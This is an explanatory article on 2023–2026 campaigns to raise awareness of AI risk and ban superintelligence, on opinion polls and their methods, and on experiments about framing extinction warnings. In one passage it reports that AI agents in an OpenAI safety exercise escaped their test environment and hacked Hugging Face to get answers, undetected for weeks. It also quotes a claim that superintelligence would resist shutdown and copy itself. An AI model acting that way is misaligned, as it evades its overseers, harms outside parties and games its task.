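# Public awareness campaigns about AI risk and legal limits on developing powerful AI systems

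## What the campaigns ask for and how they began

In public awareness campaigns about AI risk, advocacy groups try to persuade citizens and lawmakers that artificial intelligence more capable than people could escape human control. Most of these groups also want the law to stop companies from building such systems, either permanently or until someone can show that they are safe. The campaigns took their present form in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and by September 2026 legislators in the United Kingdom and the United States had introduced bills to ban the most powerful kind of AI. The best-known groups are ControlAI, PauseAI, Stop AI, the Future of Life Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They agree more about the danger than about the remedy, and their methods range from private briefings for members of Parliament to blockades of company offices.

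### Basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was one in March 2023, but newer models surpassed it long ago. A rule about "frontier models" therefore covers different systems from year to year unless its drafters set a measurable threshold.

Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), usually means AI that exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks. The Future of Life Institute press release *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. ControlAI instead emphasises power, describing AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". A system could be highly skilled without being this powerful. For example, it might beat every living mathematician and still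 depend on people for its hardware and electricity. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that does at least as well as people at a wide range of tasks. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in September 2026 that the company's new model Astra might already qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who sponsors the UK bill, set out the campaigners' view in PoliticsHome, writing that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would resist shutdown, copy itself and improve itself. Self-improvement matters to the argument because AI systems that design better AI systems, which then do the same, could advance too quickly for anyone to supervise, a process researchers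 call recursive self-improvement. British ministers speak more cautiously. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that a parliamentarian asked in February 2026 how the technology department defines loss of control. The minister Kanishka Narayan replied that models may behave in unforeseen ways and that many experts take seriously the possibility of losing control as a result.

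Campaigners and their allies can now point to an incident at OpenAI. During a safety exercise, more than a thousand AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped their test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to find answers to their assignment, Axios reported. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The campaigners fear a similar incident that nobody can stop even after discovering it.

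### Three public statements

The Future of Life Institute made the first widely noticed demand in March 2023. Its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 "for at least 6 months". The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor. If the labs could not arrange that quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, and independent auditors would check compliance. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the pause would not halt AI research as a whole or affect products already on the market, which made the demand narrower than many headlines implied.

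More than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed the letter, including Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders. The total has since reached 31,810, but no lab paused and no government stepped in. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented when Fortune (2023) covered the letter.

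Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that proposed no policy. Its signatories held that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among them Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the chief executives of three leading labs. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited computer scientists, also signed, but Meta's leaders did not. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 names. The lab heads were probably able to sign because the statement did not oblige them to change what they were doing.

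No law followed directly from it, but campaigners have relied on it ever since. ControlAI opens its public appeal with the sentence and photographs of its signatories. ControlAI's staff also complain that fewer people know of the sentence than AI researchers assume. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour write that they have met lawmakers more than 300 times and that most of those lawmakers had never heard of the 2023 statement.

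The third statement again made a concrete demand, and a much stronger one. On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute launched its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would end only if scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and if the plan also had "strong public buy-in". Nobody has specified who would certify the consensus or how large a majority would count as strong buy-in.

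The signatories were politically diverse. Hardin names the Trump ally Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, along with a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, Prince Harry, and five Nobel laureates. The lab heads who signed the 2023 statement did not sign this one; Miotti and colleagues observe that no other statement has been signed by both top AI scientists and the chief executives of top AI companies. The statement's site at one point showed 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition. The Future of Life Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* gives a count of 134,015.

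Signatories disagree about what they signed. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal demand for a global ban. Both readings are fair because the prohibition has conditions. People who expect developers to meet those conditions can read it as a safety standard, while people who think developers never will can read it as a permanent ban. No government has adopted the prohibition.

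### The groups

The Future of Life Institute was founded in 2014 by a group that included the physicist Max Tegmark and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. It has more than 35 staff, and its largest gift came in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. It called for a licensing system in an October 2023 joint letter with the youth group Encode Justice, for the prohibition in 2025, and for immediate pressure on companies to limit recursive self-improvement in September 2026.

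The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, California, is older. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000 under another name, and for most of its history its staff did technical research. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, and the institute now wants an international agreement to halt work towards superintelligence. Tallinn is one of its funders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* recommends $1.607 million of Tallinn's money for MIRI, of which $1.392 million was a matching pledge that MIRI could collect only by raising money from other donors.

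Andrea Miotti founded ControlAI in October 2023. It operates as a nonprofit company in the UK and as a 501(c)(4) in the US, a tax status that permits extensive lobbying. ControlAI had fewer than 15 staff in 2025, and the German Bundestag's lobby register lists donations as ControlAI's main source of income. It first campaigned on other subjects, including deepfakes, but since the end of 2024 it has worked only on extinction risk, with the goal of an international prohibition on superintelligence.

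PauseAI began in Utrecht in May 2023, when Joep Meindertsma set his job aside to start it. The group took its inspiration and name from the March letter, and the Future of Life Institute is now its largest single funder, according to Goldman (2026) in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. Da Rui and Fournes, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, report that it spent under $600,000 over three years and has a presence in more than 15 countries. PauseAI asks for a pause on advanced general-purpose AI, which a binding treaty would eventually secure. PauseAI US, led by Holly Elmore, is a separate organisation.

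Stop AI split from that movement in 2024. Its founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, wanted to break the law through civil disobedience, and Elmore told Goldman, "I kicked them out." The group demands a permanent global ban on superintelligence, according to KALW's *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* (2025). Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reports that San Francisco prosecutors charged Wynd Kaufmyn, a Stop AI organiser, with trespassing and other misdemeanours over a blockade of OpenAI's headquarters. Stop AI says it removed both founders in 2025 and has always been nonviolent.

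These five groups are not fully independent of one another. Tallinn co-founded one and funds another, and the Future of Life Institute supports a third. Agreement among them is therefore weaker evidence of wide support than it would be if each had developed separately, though shared donors do not make their arguments wrong.

### The opponents

Opponents have quite different reasons. Companies and investors fund groups that lobby against strict AI rules, such as Leading the Future, a super PAC (a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, independently of candidates). Free-market institutes such as the Cato Institute object on principle to restricting a technology before it has done harm.

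The Trump administration favours rapid AI development, and in December 2025 Trump signed an order to limit state-level AI rules, as Gizmodo notes. But in an April 2026 interview he agreed that there should be a "kill switch" for AI. In Britain, the Labour government has declined to back Sobel's bill, though *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government is exploring narrower measures against national security risks.

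Other critics share the campaigners' distrust of AI companies but argue that talk of apocalypse is a kind of advertising that makes the industry's products sound immensely powerful. They say lawmakers should attend to harms that people already suffer. Still others object to the rhetoric. After a man allegedly tried to firebomb Altman's home in April 2026, the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt told Goldman that warnings of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young followers. The suspect had posted on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack and said he had never been a member.

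### Four different demands

Campaigners, journalists and lawmakers often use "regulation", "pause" and "ban" loosely. The table separates four demands by what each would require of a company.

| Demand | What a developer must do | Who asks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency rules | Disclose safety plans, test results or accidents; it may still build what it likes | Many AI policy groups, as a minimum; none of the five groups above would stop there |
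| Licensing | Get official approval before training or releasing a model | Future of Life Institute, with Encode Justice, in October 2023 |
| Pause | Halt development above some level of capability for a time | PauseAI; Future of Life Institute in March 2023 |
| Prohibition | Never build the banned class of system; doing so is an offence, with no end date | ControlAI, MIRI and Stop AI; Future of Life Institute, with two conditions for lifting it |

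A pause could cost companies more in the short run than a ban on superintelligence, even though it sounds milder. PauseAI would stop work on the general-purpose models that labs are training now, while a ban would cover systems that are further off. The difference is smaller in practice, because governments enforcing a ban would have to stop companies well before they reached superintelligence. Miotti and colleagues concede that a prohibition would, at a minimum, significantly slow improvements in general-purpose AI and mean giving up economic and military advantages. A pause could also be long. PauseAI's *About Us* proposes that it last until developers can prove that frontier AI is safe and keep it under democratic control, which might take decades. Hassabis and Amodei, who both head AI labs, said in early 2026 that they would support a slowdown if other countries joined.

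The looseness also affects how to read the campaigns' own counts of supporters. More than 125 UK lawmakers back ControlAI's campaign, according to Fortune (2026). The statement ControlAI asks them to support describes superintelligent AI as a threat to national and global security but calls for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", so a lawmaker could endorse all of it and still favour licensing over a ban.

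The bills of September 2026 go further than that statement. On 3 September Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has set safety rules. On 8 September Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, drafted by ControlAI, which would prohibit superintelligence in the UK and oblige the government to seek a global ban. It is a private member's bill, meaning one introduced by an MP who is not a minister, and few such bills become law.

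## Awareness, concern and political priority: what surveys measure

Supporters of the September 2026 bills can cite polls in which about two thirds of American voters back a ban on superintelligence. Opponents can cite the survey behind the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), in which only 21% of likely US voters chose a temporary ban on more powerful AI when the alternative was mandatory safety standards. Both results probably reflect people's answers accurately. They differ because the pollsters asked about different things and offered different choices.

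### What "awareness" can mean

Public awareness of AI risk can mean having heard of a risk, thinking it likely, worrying about it, ranking it above other issues (which political scientists call salience), supporting a law against it, or doing something about it. A person can do some of these without the others. For example, someone who has never heard the phrase "loss of control" may feel uneasy about AI in general and tell a pollster that superintelligence should be illegal, but vote based on grocery prices.

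Pollsters usually measure knowledge by asking people to rate their own. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March 2026 that 45% of US adults felt they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI, compared with 47% in April 2025. People did not feel better informed after a year of heavy news coverage. The question was about AI in general, so it doesn't measure how many people have heard the campaigners' specific argument.

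Fewer people seem to accept that argument than support the remedy. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reported that few Americans expected expert-level AI to lead quickly to superhuman AI, the step that makes recursive self-improvement frightening. Yet the institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reported that 64% of adults wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until developers prove it safe, and that 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development. Those shares add up to 137%, so at least 37% must have endorsed both. Some of them may have wanted a halt first and slow progress afterwards, while others were probably expressing general caution in both answers.

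How much worry a poll finds depends on what it asks about. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% "very" and 35% "somewhat"). But when Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. ControlAI and MIRI campaign mainly about autonomous systems, the risk fewer people chose. In the spring, YouGov (2026) let 1,099 adult citizens select any feelings that applied to them, and 47% selected "concerned". Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 6,594 people in March and found that 57% thought AI was moving too fast, but optimists about its future narrowly outnumbered pessimists, by 44% to 41%.

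Salience is harder to measure, because a respondent can call everything important. AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 US adults on 24–28 September 2026. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Nearly as many said the same about protecting workers, and majorities said it about the environment and the economy.

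When people rank their concerns, they have to leave some out. The research firm Public First asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries about their top concerns for the next five years, and just over a third included AI development, according to GZERO Media (2026). That put AI ahead of immigration and energy security. However, "AI development" can cover lost jobs and deepfakes as well as loss of control, so the result does not show that a third of respondents rank superintelligence highly. AI may also matter to voters because they expect it to worsen problems they already worry about. In a Swedish survey by Futurion (2026), respondents saw war and terrorism, along with crime and violence, as the largest social problems, and they expected AI to worsen both.

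Voters can care about an issue without it changing how they vote. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported just before the midterm elections that over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Such opposition can affect how people vote only if they see a difference between the candidates, and many do not. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported AP-NORC figures showing that 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither party.

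Action is rarer than any of these attitudes. In the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), 69% of likely US voters agreed with a sentence very close to the institute's own *Statement on Superintelligence*. More than 150 million Americans vote in a presidential election, so 69% would be over 100 million people. The statement itself has about 134,000 signatures worldwide. The comparison is a little unfair because most people have never been invited to sign, but even a large correction for that would leave a very large gap. Worried people also keep using AI. In Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), 48% of daily AI users said they were worried about it.

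### Support for a ban depends on the alternative

The Future of Life Institute surveyed 1,004 likely voters online on 19–20 February 2026. It asked whether they agreed with a prohibition on superintelligence that would lift once there was scientific consensus on safety and strong public backing, the same conditions as in the institute's 2025 statement. About 69% agreed, 9% disagreed and 22% did neither, a substantial share for such an alarming-sounding question.

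In September, Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders–Casar proposal itself, which would temporarily pause advanced AI and permanently prohibit superintelligence. Common Dreams reported that 68% supported it and 25% opposed it, with 63% of Republicans in favour. Opposition was nearly three times as high as in the institute's survey, perhaps because the bill's ban is permanent and comes with a pause on current work. Respondents gave one answer for both measures, so the poll doesn't show how many wanted the ban without the pause.

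The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that polls on AI regulation, did the most useful work on alternatives. On 10–11 June it presented 1,007 likely voters with several versions of the choice. The ban described in the poll would have stopped companies from building systems more powerful than existing ones until research proved them safe.

| Poll | What respondents chose between | Ban or halt | Alternative |
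|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, February 2026 | Agree or disagree with prohibiting superintelligence until there is scientific consensus and public support | 69% | 9% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Agree or disagree that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can demonstrate control | 82% | 8% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A temporary ban on more powerful systems, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
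| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A temporary ban on more powerful systems, or mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Support or oppose a pause plus a permanent superintelligence ban | 68% | 25% |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Four options on pace, including stopping until safety can be evaluated and slowing down | 30% | 47% (slow down) |

Support for the temporary ban fell by 42 points when respondents could also choose mandatory standards. The institute concluded that the 63% looked like "a refusal of the unregulated alternative more than a call for prohibition". Quinnipiac's result fits that reading, and so does CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September poll in which Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. People who want something done will accept a ban if the only alternative is nothing, but most of them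 choose a middle option when they have one.

Campaigners can still reasonably reply that the ban in the June survey covered anything more powerful than existing models, which makes it closer to PauseAI's demand than to ControlAI's. A voter could reject it and still want superintelligence outlawed. The standards option also included guardrails to stop AI from evading human control, so some of the 66% may have expected it to achieve the same goal as a ban. None of the questions in the table offers the choice lawmakers face, between prohibiting only superintelligence and letting a regulator license it.

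### Sampling error and wording

The margin of error that pollsters publish covers only sampling error, the chance difference between a random sample and the population it was drawn from. For a share *p* in a simple random sample of *n* people, the 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). It is widest when opinion splits evenly (*p* = 0.5). With 1,004 people, that gives 1.96 × √(0.25/1,004), or about 3.1 percentage points.

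The Future of Life Institute reports a larger margin of error for its survey, 4.7 points. It weighted the answers by gender, race, education, age, past vote and performance on attention checks, and such weighting usually reduces precision because some respondents count for much more than others. A simple random sample of about 435 people would have the same margin. With that margin, true agreement with the institute's sentence would lie between 64% and 74%.

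The margin of error does not account for question wording. A leading question put to every voter in the country would have no sampling error but would still bias the answers. Fox News warns alongside its own poll on AI regulation that "question wording and order can influence results". In the AI Policy Institute's survey, changing the alternative offered to respondents moved support for a ban by ten times the stated margin of 4.2 points. The formula for the margin also assumes random selection, but the institute recruited from online panels that people volunteer to join. AP-NORC uses a panel that NORC selects by random methods, so its margin of 2.9 points is easier to trust.

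Surveys that ask people to choose between two opposing statements can raise support for one by bundling several ideas into it. In the Future of Life Institute's headline result, 80% favoured one vision of AI and 10% favoured another. The popular vision had humans in charge, protected children, strong privacy rights, limits on concentrated power and accountable companies. The other had fast progress, few heavy rules and markets deciding what works. A parent who cares only about chatbots and children would choose the first vision, and so would someone who wants every AI lab closed. The institute's summary of the second vision leaves out what a defender of rapid development would probably mention first, such as new medicines or competition with China.

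A sponsor can also introduce a worry through the wording of a question. In September 2025 the advocacy group Demand Progress commissioned a poll of 2,000 adults. Its *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) asked whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous", and gave as examples developing biological or nuclear weapons and blackmailing users. About 63% said yes. But because the question asks only whether AI "could" be used this way, even a respondent who puts the chance at one in a thousand should say yes. And because the sponsor supplied the examples, the answers cannot show whether people had already thought of such dangers.

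Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement they hear, especially on a subject they have hardly considered. A pollster can check for this by giving half the sample the reverse statement, such as "Companies should be free to build AI smarter than humans." The AI Policy Institute's three agree-or-disagree statements about control were all worded in the same direction, and between 82% and 86% of respondents agreed. Its forced-choice questions on federal oversight produced majorities of 62% to 78%. A tendency to agree would produce a gap in this direction, but the subjects were not identical, so the gap is not an exact measure of that tendency.

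The cleanest test of alternatives in that survey concerned a ban on local data centres. When the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban. That fell to 38% when the alternative was data centres with safety rules and job protections. The institute worded the ban identically both times, so the 19-point drop must come almost entirely from the change in the alternative.

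Wording explains only part of the support for AI regulation, because majorities favour binding rules even when the question mentions a drawback. Quinnipiac, a university pollster with no bill to promote, found 86% in favour of making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Rutgers offered a choice between strict regulation because of AI's risks and minimal regulation to promote innovation; 59% chose strict regulation and 25% chose minimal. Majority support for a ban, however, has so far depended on which alternatives the pollster offers.

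### An experiment in seven countries

A conjoint experiment avoids some of these problems by varying several features of a policy at random, so that researchers can estimate how much each one affects people's choices. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports one conducted in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. Respondents saw pairs of imaginary regulatory proposals and picked one from each pair. A proposal could aim at innovation or safety, put government or companies in charge, and operate nationally or internationally. Before each block of questions, which covered AI in the workplace, policing or warfare, respondents read a balanced account of benefits and risks.

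Respondents chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation, or roughly 56% against 44%, since exactly half of all proposals win. The preferences for government over companies and for international over national rules were each only about a quarter as large. The 12-point gap can't be compared directly with the Future of Life Institute's 80% to 10%, because the institute counted people who preferred one whole package, while Lundgren and Tallberg measured the effect of a single feature as all the others varied.

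The preference for safety was strongest in the UK, Germany and the US, modest in India, and too small in China to distinguish from chance. Chinese respondents preferred national to international regulation, and Americans had no clear preference. This matters for any campaign that wants a treaty, because a global ban would need the cooperation of these two countries most. Lundgren and Tallberg did not offer a pause or a prohibition as an option, and none of their three settings involved superintelligence, so their data show the direction of people's preferences but not how strict a limit they would support.

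The seven-country data also complicate an earlier finding about trust. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a nationally representative US survey from 2023, the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey (AIMS). It found that people who trusted government more were more likely to support both slowing AI and banning some systems, while trust in AI companies was associated with less support. In the seven-country data, neither kind of trust was related to support for regulating AI. The later researchers asked only whether AI "requires regulation", which is milder than a ban, and trust may matter more when the measure is drastic. In both studies, people who saw AI as risky were the most supportive of restricting it.

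### Whether concern is rising

Some people working on AI safety say that public concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years, which would suggest that the campaigns are losing ground. They credit the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that studies public attitudes to AI. The foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) describes a survey of more than 10,000 people in the US and Europe, and presents the public as increasingly doubtful that AI is a net benefit. One survey cannot establish a fall over two years. The 67% would have to come from an earlier poll, and the two figures can be compared only if both pollsters asked comparable samples the same question. Until somebody produces the earlier poll and its wording, the fall is unconfirmed and campaigners should not plan around it.

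Most repeated questions show the opposite trend, although they cover different topics. The share of Americans who told Quinnipiac that government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026. Rutgers found that the share angry about AI grew from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Gallup (2026) reported that Americans, especially young adults, had become less positive about AI after two years of improving attitudes. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% said there was too little regulation of AI in February and March and 68% in June and July, but with about 1,300 people surveyed each time, the difference could easily be chance. These trends cast doubt on the Seismic figure but do not refute it, because anger, pessimism about AI and demand for rules could all grow while fear of losing control shrank.

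Treating different pollsters' results as one series would be just as misleading. In February 2026, 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Blue Rose Research found 57% in March, YouGov 71% in mid-May, and AP-NORC 64% in late September. These differences more likely come from the pollsters' samples, wordings and answer options than from swings in opinion within eight months. Pew and Blue Rose recorded about 15% as "not sure", while nearly everyone in AP-NORC's poll chose one of its three substantive answers. YouGov changed its wording slightly within three weeks, and YouGov (2026) then found 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents saying "too quickly", which puts the overall share below the 71% of mid-May. A clear majority gave that answer in every poll,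 so the level of unease is well established, but it is unclear whether it is rising or falling. To track fear of AI systems themselves, a pollster would have to repeat one question unchanged for several years, and Quinnipiac's item on human survival would be a good one to start with.

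## How the risk is described, and which descriptions persuade

Campaigners who want more people to worry about losing control of AI have to choose a framing, which means deciding which aspect of a risk to put first and how to describe it. For example, two leaflets can ask for the same law, but one might open with the end of humanity and the other with a teenager who confides only in a chatbot.

The table gives five framings, each with words from a campaign. Two examples come from one petition, the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *AI companies must stop putting people at risk*, which discusses dangerous chatbot answers and, a few lines later, the companies' motives.

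| Framing | What comes first | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Everybody's death | "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" (Yudkowsky and Soares's book title) |
| National security | A rival to the power of states | AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation" (ControlAI) |
| Present harms | People whom AI already hurts | "AI should help people – not put them in danger" (Center for Countering Digital Hate) |
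| Corporate power | The companies' motives | "too many AI companies are choosing speed and profit over safety" (Center for Countering Digital Hate) |
| Authority | Who is giving the warning | "Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition" (Future of Life Institute headline) |

Campaigns often mix these descriptions. ControlAI, for example, leads with extinction in its public appeal but describes a security threat in its statement for British lawmakers.

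### The case against leading with extinction

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) make the fullest argument against the extinction framing in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, though they think the danger is real. They want strong rules on AI and think a public movement is necessary to get them, but they argue, for three psychological reasons, that such a movement will not form around extinction.

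Warnings about AI takeover can fail to persuade for three reasons. First, people avoid thinking about their own death. According to terror management theory, a reminder of mortality makes people defensive, so they cling to the beliefs they already hold and dismiss the message. Second, people underestimate exponential growth. If an AI ability doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold in two years, but someone who extends the first doubling in a straight line expects only sevenfold growth, so a forecast of recursive self-improvement sounds absurd to them. Third, people engage more easily with information they can connect to their own lives, which is hard to do with an AI takeover because nobody has lived through one.

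Trippenbach and colleagues admit that they inferred all this from research on other subjects and have no experiment showing that these mechanisms operate for AI. They also discuss a counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that affected public opinion although its subject was mass death. They reply that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered the Second World War. This is plausible, but it suggests that the main obstacle is unfamiliarity, which campaigners might overcome, rather than an inability to face death.

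The researchers' evidence from public behaviour is suggestive. Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low from 2021 to 2025, with a small peak when the 2023 statement appeared. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when newspapers covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had used a chatbot. But people can care about a subject without searching for it, and the researchers call search data a limited measure. They describe concern about loss of control as steady at around 60%, which is hard to reconcile with reports that it fell to 36%. Others attribute that lower figure to the Seismic Foundation, where two of the researchers work.

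The message test is stronger evidence. On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans took part in an online maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff) exercise. Each respondent saw four short messages and chose the most and the least compelling as a reason to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They did this 15 times, with messages drawn at random from a pool of 18, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last.

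MaxDiff scores are only relative, so one theme must come last even if all 18 messages would move people to act, or if none would. Each theme also had only three messages, so one bad message could distort its score. A badly received line about an AI therapist lowered the whole mental health score, and one clumsy extinction message could have done the same for existential risk. The abstract also slightly overstates the result by calling existential risk the weakest theme "across all demographics", when it ranked fourth of six among 18- to 24-year-olds.

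### ControlAI's reply

ControlAI can respond that it persuaded more than 125 UK lawmakers with this supposedly unpersuasive message. Most of the lawmakers its staff met did not know about the 2023 statement, so the obstacle may have been a lack of information, which a meeting can remedy.

This record shows that the extinction message does not put every listener off. It doesn't show that the message persuaded better than another would have, because nobody briefed a similar group of lawmakers about jobs or children. A personal meeting is also very different from a sentence on a screen, and lawmakers who agree to meet may be more open than those who decline. Some may have signed the statement because it leads with security.

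The two sides are mostly describing different audiences. A legislator's job includes thinking about rare disasters, and supporting a statement takes little time. A member of the public reads the warning as one line among many and has to give up an evening to act on it. Warnings about extinction could therefore work well with legislators but badly on a petition page.

Trippenbach and colleagues disagree with ControlAI about what changes the law. They think lawmakers will not stand up to the industry until voters care, and they hope that anger about chatbots and children will lead to safety testing, independent audits, liability rules and transparency, which would then help against larger dangers. They concede that the process could stop at age limits for chatbots. None of the measures they list is a prohibition, so even if the process succeeded completely, ControlAI would still have to persuade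 people that superintelligence should be illegal, and it would need its original argument to do so.

### What randomised tests found

Critics have long complained that talk of extinction distracts from harms people already suffer. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) quotes a *Nature* editorial: "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this complaint in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 in the UK and the rest in the US. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, while a control group read none.

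The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the February 2024 experiment and 0.25 points in the June 2024 experiment, or about 6–7% of the scale's range. On a ten-point version of the question in June, the effect was 0.31 points, which was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

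Reading extinction headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the May experiment, people who read them rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, a borderline significant result that the larger June experiment did not reproduce. In every group, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. These results are good evidence against the complaint that extinction warnings distract ordinary readers from present harms. They provide little evidence about ministers, editors and research funders, who must divide limited time and money and may neglect one danger when they take up another.

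*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used much longer texts. The researchers recruited Americans online between January and May 2026 and randomly assigned them to one of five reading packets; 815 passed a comprehension test. Four packets explained AI systems neutrally, two of them in language that treats AI as human-like, such as "how they think". This language made little or no difference to people's views. The fifth packet, which the researchers called "Doomsday", collected warnings about catastrophic risks and major social harms, and 97 people in the final sample read it.

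The Doomsday readers came away with a less positive view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The researchers reported the strength of the evidence for these changes as Bayes factors, which compare how likely the data are if opinions changed with how likely they are if opinions did not. The factor was about 147,000 for social impact and 37 for safety testing, but these figures do not measure how much opinions changed.

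The result for loss of control, the risk that matters most to ControlAI and MIRI, was inconclusive. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about loss of control and safety testing before and after the reading, so some of the measured change in confidence may come from the change in questions. They asked the same social impact question both times, so that finding is the most reliable of the three.

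In March 2026 Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, reported a preregistered randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about various AI harms. On the trial's index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The lab had earlier argued in Waging Nonviolence (2025) that individual cases can rally people, citing Robert Williams, a Black man in Detroit whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error.

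The index ranks harms against one another, so a score of 14 does not mean that 14% of readers were willing to act. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. This is a better measure than asking what they would do, although signing at the end of a survey takes very little effort. The lab had warned in its funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, that messages which work in a controlled setting might not mobilise people outside it. Still, extinction came last in both the British trial and the American MaxDiff exercise, which used different methods, so a campaign that wants petition signatures has reason to take this result seriously.

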